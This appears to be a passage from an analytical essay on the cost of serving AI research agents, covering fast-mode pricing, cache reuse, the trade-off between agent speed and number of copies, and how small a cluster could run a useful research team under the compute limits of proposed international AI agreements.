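By the same reasoning, fast mode would now take five times as many chips per agent. Anthropic's *Fast mode* says that the mode runs the same model in a faster configuration. The speedup of up to 2.5 times applies to output, not to the wait for the first token.

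OpenAI has similar tiers. Its *Pricing* page lists GPT-6 Astra at $25 per million output tokens for batch jobs, $50 at the standard rate and $100 in fast mode. CloudZero, a company that helps businesses track cloud spending, says fast mode is up to 2.5 times as fast.

These ratios probably reflect pricing policy more than chip use. OpenAI charges double for fast mode on both Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna, whose standard output price is about a fortieth of Astra's. The chip time needed for extra speed should vary a great deal between models of such different sizes. OpenAI's batch discount is also the same, at 50%, for almost every model. The threefold cut in Anthropic's price ratio is hard to read as a threefold gain in efficiency, since better software usually benefits the standard tier too.

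The blogger mlechner gives another explanation for batch discounts in *The Economics of LLM Inference*. A company that buys enough chips for its busiest hours has idle ones at night, and can use them for training runs, experiments or jobs that customers don't need immediately. DeepSeek's service used 278 servers at its peak and about 227 on average, and the company used the spare ones for research and training at night. A batch job may be cheap because it runs on chips that would otherwise be idle, even if each token takes just as much chip time. A research project that keeps its chips busy day and night can't save money this way.

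Token prices also depend on what a company pays for its chips. In February 2026, mlechner put the price of an H100 at $6.88 an hour from Amazon on demand and a little over $1 an hour on a three-year contract with a smaller provider. This sixfold difference is unrelated to speed but as large as the original premium for fast mode. Token prices also include profit and part of the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek's published costs, at $2 per chip-hour, come to about $0.52 per million output tokens, including the cost of the chips that processed the input.

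Output tokens also account for only a small part of an agent's bill. The median request in SemiAnalysis' recorded sessions has 142,016 input tokens, 99.2% of them cached, and 444 output tokens. At standard rates, this request costs about 4.3 cents on Opus 5.5, of which 2.8 cents is for reading the cache and 0.9 cents is for output. Fast mode doubles the whole bill, including the charge for input, even though it doesn't process input any faster.

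### What latency targets cost

To keep people from waiting, operators typically aim for a first token within half a second to two seconds in a chat, and then 10 to 20 tokens per second. *Human-less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much throughput a system loses by meeting such targets when the user is a program.

Lian and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-32B on eight H20s, another NVIDIA chip for the Chinese market. The workload came from recordings of agents using tools, with 1,000 sessions of ten requests each. They removed the pauses between requests, so each reply immediately triggered the next request. They varied the context length, the number of simultaneous sessions, a cap on how much new input each step could process, and the size of the pieces into which chunked prefill cuts a new prompt.

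Each piece requires another reading of the weights, and a prompt of 64,000 tokens takes about 125 pieces of 512 tokens. These were the highest output rates for the eight chips together:

| Context | Tokens/s, prompts processed whole | Tokens/s, pieces of 512 tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 6,400 | 5,440 | 15% |
| 32,000 tokens | 5,820 | 3,490 | 40% |
| 64,000 tokens | 5,130 | 2,050 | 60% |

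Commercial services usually use larger pieces. With pieces of 8,192 tokens, which Lian and colleagues treat as the normal setting, the system produced 4,260 tokens per second with the longest contexts. Removing the limit raised throughput by 20.4%, which they report as the sacrifice. As a share of throughput without the limit, which is how the table measures losses, it is 17%. The loss was under 2% when requests arrived every two seconds on average, as they might from people.

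The abstract's claim of a 60–93% loss is much less well supported. Most of that range comes from earlier tests with very strict targets, and only the most extreme setting in the new measurements reaches 60%. Lian and colleagues also built a version of the serving software without the latency limits, and its throughput was only 5.3% higher than the standard software's. They attribute part of the shortfall to the extra work that irregular batches cause. For planning, a saving of 5% to 17% is more realistic than 60%.

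Even this may be too high for agents that reuse their context. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that caching would reduce the effect, since a server that takes most of the input from its cache has little new input to process.

They also go too far in treating latency as irrelevant to agents, because an agent cannot take its next step until a reply is complete. A target of 20 milliseconds per token, one of the strict settings in the earlier tests, means an agent speed of 50 tokens per second. Meeting it reduces throughput, as running agents faster ordinarily does. The wait for the first token can also matter, as it did for Codex in Zhu and colleagues' recordings. An operator can relax these targets for agents whose results are not urgent, but not for agents that are supposed to think faster than people.

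### Agents that wait for tools

All the figures so far are for agents that are writing. While an agent waits for a tool, it needs no place in the batch, and another agent can use it. On average:

chips per agent = chips per writing agent × share of time spent writing

Suppose an agent writes 460 tokens and then waits six seconds for a tool, again and again. With AI 2027's original speeds, this gives:

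| | 45 tokens/s | 230 tokens/s | 1,350 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write 460 tokens | 10.2 s | 2.0 s | 0.3 s |
| Time including the tool | 16.2 s | 8.0 s | 6.3 s |
| Share of time spent writing | 63% | 25% | 5% |
| Chips per agent while writing | 0.0023 | 0.013 | 1 |
| Chips per agent on average | 0.0014 | 0.0033 | 0.054 |

At 230 tokens per second, the 300 places on four chips can serve 1,200 agents. Sharing places saves the most chips for the fastest agents, because they spend the least time writing. With sharing, they need 16 times as many chips as the agents in the middle column, instead of 75 times as many. But their speed advantage is also much smaller, because each round of writing and waiting is only 1.26 times as fast.

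The batch will sometimes hold more than 300 agents because their waits aren't perfectly staggered. If agents wait independently, the number writing at any moment will usually stay between about 270 and 330. At 330, each agent's speed falls from 230 to 217 tokens per second. The variation is larger when agents all wait for the same job or start many subagents at once.

Sharing places works only if the waiting agents' caches remain available. In the middle case they fit easily, because the four chips have room for about 2,360 caches of 25 gigabytes and 1,200 agents use about half of it. The single chip with 440 agents has no room left, so sharing its places would mean moving some caches elsewhere.

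An agent that had to rebuild its cache after every tool call would use about 75 times as much chip time on rebuilding as on writing. Reprocessing 20,000 tokens takes 400,000 trillion operations, which would take one of AI 2027's chips two seconds at its 8-bit rate. Writing the 460 tokens takes only 0.027 seconds of one chip's time in the middle case.

When memory is full, keeping a cache also uses up chip time, because the cache occupies 1/440 of the chip's memory. This adds up to two seconds of chip time after about 15 minutes. The operator should keep the cache for shorter waits and move it out or delete it for longer ones. Moving it is usually better than deleting it, since reloading was about eight times as fast as recomputing in the AMD test. DeepSeek's service stored caches on disk and took 56% of its input tokens from there.

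Copying caches to ordinary memory helps only if the serving software loads them back. Lian and colleagues found that SGLang, a widely used serving program, copied caches there when the chips ran out of memory but never reloaded them. It processed the whole context again instead, so the copying only wasted time.

Anthropic's prices reflect the same choice between keeping a cache and rebuilding it. For Opus 5.5, storing a million tokens costs $5 for five minutes or $8 for an hour, and reading them back costs $0.20. For a context of 142,016 tokens, resuming from the cache costs about 3 cents and rebuilding it costs 71 cents. Storing the whole context for an hour instead of five minutes adds 43 cents, which pays for itself if the agent waits between five minutes and an hour even once.

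Switching speeds can also mean paying for the context again. Fast and standard mode keep separate caches, according to the Claude Code edition of Anthropic's *Fast mode*. Turning on fast mode for the first time mid-session, with 142,016 tokens of context, would cost $1.14 in input alone. A project that sped up its agents only at critical moments would pay this charge each time an agent with a long context first switched to fast mode. Anthropic recommends standard mode for long autonomous tasks.

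Rebuilding the cache adds little to chip use when experiments are long. An agent that waits 1.6 hours for a training run, as in Zhou and colleagues' project, can give up its cache and rebuild it afterwards. The rebuild takes two seconds of chip time, which averages out to 0.00035 chips per agent over the whole wait, about a tenth of what the agent with the six-second tool uses.

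## Deciding how much speed to buy with a limited number of chips

With 1,000 of AI 2027's hypothetical chips, a company could run 440,000 agents at 45 tokens per second each, 75,000 at 230, or 1,000 at 1,350. The slowest setting produces the most tokens, about 20 million per second, compared with 17 million and 1.35 million for the other two. It would also produce the most research if the 440,000 agents could divide the work perfectly, but that is unlikely.

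### Fast agents or many agents

The case for speed is that some research steps must be done in order. An agent can design a better second experiment after seeing the result of the first, and a thousand agents working in parallel still have to wait for that result. Copies of the same model are also likely to have similar ideas, so they duplicate more of each other's work than a thousand people would.

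AI 2027 gives some weight to this argument. For 2027 it assumes a "roughly even preference" for copies and speed, an assumption it describes as naive speculation. It expects the preference to shift slightly towards speed in 2028, because each additional copy will add less as models approach the limits of intelligence. It also expects new hardware to be in wide use by then.

The case for many slower agents is that experiments often limit the pace of research. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* makes this point against the AI 2027 forecast, whose own computing budget partly supports it. Throughout 2027, the leading company in the forecast uses 6% of its computing power to run research agents, while the share for experiments rises from 14% to 35%. AI 2027 keeps the agents' share at 6% because research labour is already abundant and more agents would take chips away from experiments. This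 is a reason not to give more computing power to agents, though, whether they are fast or slow.

Projects can also try many ideas in parallel. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the hardware behind 36 improvements that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in training. About half of them would have been possible with at most eight H100s, so a project with 1,000 H100s for experiments could test about 125 ideas of that size at once. But some work has to happen in order. The 36 improvements include the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, and FlashAttention, a faster way of computing the transformer's attention from 2022. FlashAttention could not have been developed without the transformer.

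Some estimates treat speed and the number of copies as interchangeable. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers models that need 100 times as much computation per task. A company could then run a hundredth as many copies or, "somewhat equivalently", run the same number at a hundredth of the speed. Both reduce the total amount of AI work per day by the same factor. But if copies duplicate each other's work, losing 99% of them sacrifices less useful work than slowing them all down by that factor.

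### A model with one unknown

A simple formula captures the disagreement:

output = speed × copies^k

The exponent k measures how well research divides among copies. At k = 1, doubling the number of copies doubles the output. At k = 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many copies, and at k = 0 extra copies add nothing. Speed has no exponent because an agent that is twice as fast does two days' work in one day. In Ord's example with k = 0.5, running a hundredth as many copies cuts output tenfold, while running the copies at a hundredth of the speed cuts it a hundredfold.

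The next table applies the formula to the three settings, with the output of the middle one set to 100 in each row.

| | 440,000 agents at 45 tokens/s | 75,000 agents at 230 tokens/s | 1,000 agents at 1,350 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.3 | 33 | 100 | 161 |
| k = 0.5 | 47 | 100 | 68 |
| k = 0.8 | 81 | 100 | 19 |
| k = 1 | 115 | 100 | 8 |

The middle setting wins at 0.5 and 0.8, and the fastest wins at 0.3. The slowest wins only if research divides almost perfectly.

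A general rule follows from the identity for chips per agent. If C chips each produce T tokens per second, they can run C × T / s agents at speed s. Putting this into the formula gives:

output = s × (C × T / s)^k = C^k × s^(1 − k) × T^k

A 1% increase in speed therefore raises output by about (1 − k)%, and a 1% fall in throughput per chip lowers it by about k%. Extra speed is worth buying until a further 1% costs this much throughput per chip:

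acceptable loss = (1 − k) / k %

The acceptable loss of throughput for each 1% gain in speed is 2.3% at k = 0.3, 1% at k = 0.5 and 0.25% at k = 0.8. Going from 45 to 230 tokens per second reduces throughput by an average of only 0.08% for each 1% gain in speed, so it is worthwhile for any k below 0.92. Going from 230 to 1,350 reduces throughput by 1.4% for each 1% gain, so it is worthwhile only if k is below 0.41.

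### Choosing the batch size with the same rule

The operator of an instance with a fixed number of chips can use the formula to choose a batch size. At a given speed, adding 1% more agents raises output by k%, but it also lengthens the step because the chips have more caches to read. If reading caches takes up 40% of the step, the step becomes 0.4% longer and every agent 0.4% slower. Output is therefore highest when cache reading takes up a fraction k of the step, provided the caches fit in memory and nothing else in the step grows with the batch.

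By this test, the batch of 10 in the fastest setting is far too small. Caches make up only 5% of what its chips read, which would be right if k were 0.05. At k = 0.3, the best batch for the same ten chips is about 86. A batch of 100, at 960 tokens per second per agent, yields 42% more output than the fastest setting at k = 0.3, and 52% more than the middle setting at k = 0.5. AI 2027's two extremes show the range, but an operator who wants fast agents would do better with a setting between them.

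The rule gives more modest speeds on existing hardware. In Epoch AI's calibrated formula for Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack, the fixed delay and the reading of weights take 7.9 milliseconds. For agents with 128,000 tokens of context, the results are:

| | k = 0.3 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best batch size | 150 | 340 | 1,400 |
| Tokens/s per agent | 89 | 63 | 25 |

The formula is too optimistic for a whole rack, so the real speeds would be lower. Even an operator who thinks copies add little would choose a speed well below the rack's maximum of nearly 200 tokens per second.

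### What weakens the case for the highest speeds

The fastest setting produces the most output at k = 0.3 if chips exchange results without delay. If each exchange takes 1 microsecond, the middle setting produces 19% more output than the fastest at k = 0.3, and the fastest produces the most only when k is below 0.26.

Waiting for tools matters even more. With a six-second wait after every 460 tokens, the fastest agents work only 1.26 times as fast as the middle ones but need 16 times as many chips. The fastest setting would then be the better choice only if k were below about 0.08.

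The acceptable loss of throughput is proportional to the share of time that agents spend writing. In Zhou and colleagues' project, where reasoning took up 3.6% of the agents' time, a 1% increase in speed would justify losing only 0.036% of throughput per chip at k = 0.5. Such a project should run its agents at whatever speed gives the highest throughput per chip.

The value of k is poorly known. Forecasters have used the illustration that tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast, which corresponds to k = 0.37. This is a judgement about human researchers, who differ in knowledge and skill. Copies of one model do not, so they may duplicate more work, although they can also share what they learn more easily. A single exponent also probably does not hold from 1,000 copies to 440,000.

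AI 2027 does not state a value for k. Its forecast for early 2027 uses the middle setting, which is the best of the three for any k between 0.41 and 0.92. That range is too wide to count as an estimate, and the illustrative 0.37 lies just outside it. At 0.37, the fastest setting is better than the middle one if exchanges take no time, but worse if they take 1 microsecond.

The formula also leaves out the chips that run experiments. AI 2027 gives experiments almost six times as much computing power as agents by late 2027. If new ideas are already waiting for chips to test them, extra output from agents is worth little, whether it comes from faster agents or more copies. The rule is still useful then, because the setting that gets the most output from a fixed number of chips also needs the fewest chips for a fixed output, leaving the rest for experiments.

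### How small a research cluster could be

A company choosing a speed wants the best setting, but an inspector checking compliance with an international agreement needs to know the smallest cluster on which a hidden project could run a useful team of research agents. If the inspector's estimate is too high, they will overlook smaller clusters that could run such a team.

The chips must have enough memory to hold the model, which sets a minimum number of chips. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, enough for the 500 gigabytes of a trillion-weight model at 4 bits per weight. The remaining 140 gigabytes can hold the caches of 35 agents with 128,000 tokens each, if the model's caches are as compact as Kimi K2.6's. Applying Epoch AI's calibration to H100s gives an estimate of about 18 tokens per second for each agent.

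The minimum number of chips depends on the size of the model. AI 2027's 10-trillion-weight model would need 63 H100s, while the 2-trillion-weight model it predicts by the end of 2027 would need 13. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from smaller models, so the minimum is likely to fall.

The amount of work sets another minimum on the number of chips. Suppose a project needs as much thinking as 1,000 researchers do in eight-hour days. At AI 2027's rate of ten words per second, or 48,000 tokens per hour, that is 384 million tokens a day, or about 4,400 per second. Filling the memory with agents and letting them run slowly uses the fewest chips. About 25 H100s could produce enough tokens this way, running 370 agents at 12 tokens per second each. For the work of 100 researchers, the minimum set by memory would be enough.

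This estimate depends heavily on how many tokens a model needs to do an hour of human work. At 600,000 tokens per hour instead of 48,000, the cluster would need about 240 H100s. Both estimates cover only decoding and assume that the agents write without pause. The cluster would need additional chips to process input. In DeepSeek's service, those chips made up about 42% of the total.

Requiring faster agents raises the minimum number of chips. The table below shows how many H100s the project needs to generate 4,400 tokens per second in total, which takes fewer agents as they get faster. It also shows how many it needs to run 370 agents, whatever their speed.

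| Tokens/s per agent | Multiple of human thinking speed, at 10 words/s | H100s for 4,400 tokens/s in total | H100s for 370 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 | 25 | 25 |
| 50 | 3.8 | 52 | 130 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 96 | 390 |
| 150 | 11 | 210 | 1,180 |

The chip counts for the higher speeds are probably too low for conventional decoding, because links between H100 servers are slow and the calibration comes from tests on small groups of chips. Guessed tokens would reduce the number of chips needed. If they doubled the number of tokens per pass, the project could run agents at 100 tokens per second each, for a total of 4,400, on about 45 H100s instead of 96.

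An inspector estimating the minimum number of chips a project needs should assume slow agents in large batches. An inspector who assumed that agents must run at 100 tokens per second would conclude that the project needs at least 96 H100s, and would disregard clusters of 25 to 95 that could do the same amount of thinking with slower agents. At 12 tokens per second, an agent thinks at 90% of human speed by AI 2027's rate. Running around the clock, it would get through a researcher's 2,000 working hours of thought in 93 days.

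A higher bound is justified if the project has a specific reason to need speed, such as a deadline. If a chain of dependent steps takes a person a year of thinking and the project has to finish it in two weeks, the agent must produce about 80 tokens per second. Adding agents can't replace that speed. The inspector then has to judge how long the chain is, which is much harder than counting chips.

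Experiments may need far more hardware than the agents do. According to Barnett, the hardware used to develop new training methods has roughly doubled each year, and on that trend the median method will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028, or 40 times the minimum for slow agents. Some methods need many chips even if they use little total computation. ZeRO, a way of dividing training over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

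Raising the lower bound to 1,000 H100s on this basis would be risky. About half of Barnett's 36 methods fit on eight H100s, and researchers with less hardware could have run smaller experiments or let them run longer. But he counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced each method. Failed attempts and later tests at larger scale would add to the total, and his list excludes the closed models of the leading companies. Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods dramatically. An inspector therefore can't reliably rule out small clusters on the grounds that research requires experiments.

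### The limits in proposed agreements

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superhuman AI would probably be catastrophic, has drafted an agreement that sets a very low limit on unmonitored clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require states to place any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is a unit of arithmetic speed equal to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The draft also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A cluster of this size cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares it to that of a well-funded university laboratory.

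*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the limits in two other proposals, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre. Both proposals set limits in operations per second, requiring a licence for clusters above a lower limit and prohibiting clusters above a higher one. The table converts these limits to H100s at the 16-bit rate. The last column shows how many agents could run at about 12 tokens per second just below each lower limit, using a model like Kimi K2.6 on groups of 16 H100s.

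| Proposal | Monitoring or licence required above | Prohibited above | Agents below the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s, or 1,280 GB of memory | no separate limit on cluster size | 195 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 operations/s (100 H100s) | 10^19 (10,000 H100s) | 1,200 |
| Aguirre | 10^18 operations/s (1,000 H100s) | 10^20 (100,000 H100s) | 12,000 |

Even the strictest limit allows a substantial team. The 195 agents would produce about 2,300 tokens per second if they wrote without pause. That equals the thinking of about 520 researchers if each thinks at 48,000 tokens per hour, or about 40 at 600,000 tokens per hour. However, the agents would leave no chips for experiments, and the model's ability would limit the quality of their work.

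Scher and colleagues derived their limit from training instead. At 8-bit precision and half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, above which the draft requires monitoring of a training run, and two years to reach 10^24, above which it prohibits training. The limit makes sense by this standard, since few projects would wait two years for a single training run.

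The draft largely doesn't cover running existing models, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk. They write that once someone has trained a model that can largely automate AI development, an agreement must control the use of models as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. They want to stop development before that point. The 16-chip limit is therefore adequate only if no model already in circulation can do the research. Ord raises the related concern that rules based on training compute become less useful as models' abilities depend more on the compute used to run them, which doesn't have to be in a single large data centre.

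Scher and colleagues allow for lowering the limit, for example to eight H100-equivalents. According to MIRI, the director of the agreement's technical body could make such a change immediately in an emergency, but it would lapse after thirty days without approval from the executive council, initially the United States and China. If the limit were halved and the memory limit also fell by half, to 640 gigabytes, the number of agents would fall by more than half, from 195 to 35, because the weights would still take up 500 gigabytes.

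*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), discussing limits in general, points out that a smaller cluster can usually do the same work as a slightly larger one in slightly more time. For agents, this holds only as long as the model fits in memory. Under the 1,280-gigabyte limit, a cluster cannot hold a model with more than about 2.6 trillion weights at 4 bits each. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, would be slightly too large, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, would fit with room for caches.

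Low limits are also hard to enforce. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 100 high-end gaming processors have as much computing power as 33 H100s, so a limit in the tens of chips would also cover consumer hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10,000 H100s, 600 times the limit in MIRI's draft. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves instead of relying on finding data centres.

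### What H100-equivalents leave out

All three proposals measure clusters mainly by arithmetic speed. Scher and colleagues say that a chip's operations per second matter more than its other properties, such as high-bandwidth memory. This is reasonable for training but not for running agents, because how many agents a cluster can run, and how fast, depends largely on memory.

Counting chips by arithmetic and counting them by bandwidth can give very different results. AI 2027 treats its 1,000 chips as equal to 100,000 H100s by arithmetic but 200,000 by bandwidth. It lists Cerebras' WSE-3 wafer as having the bandwidth of about 5,800 H100s, although the wafer has 44 gigabytes of memory, little more than half as much as one H100.

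The H200 is a more practical example, because it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. An inspector who counts H100-equivalents would treat the two chips as identical. But a project that needs 25 H100s to do the work of 1,000 researchers would need only about 17 H200s, because the H200 has larger and faster memory. SemiAnalysis found a far wider gap between the two chips in its tests of DeepSeek R1.

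The memory limit in MIRI's draft accounts for some of this difference. Ten H200s would require monitoring because they have 1,410 gigabytes of memory, although they count as only ten H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten list no memory limit for the other two proposals. Under a limit of 10^17 operations per second, a project could have about 100 chips of either type, with 8 terabytes of memory if they were H100s or 14 if they were H200s.
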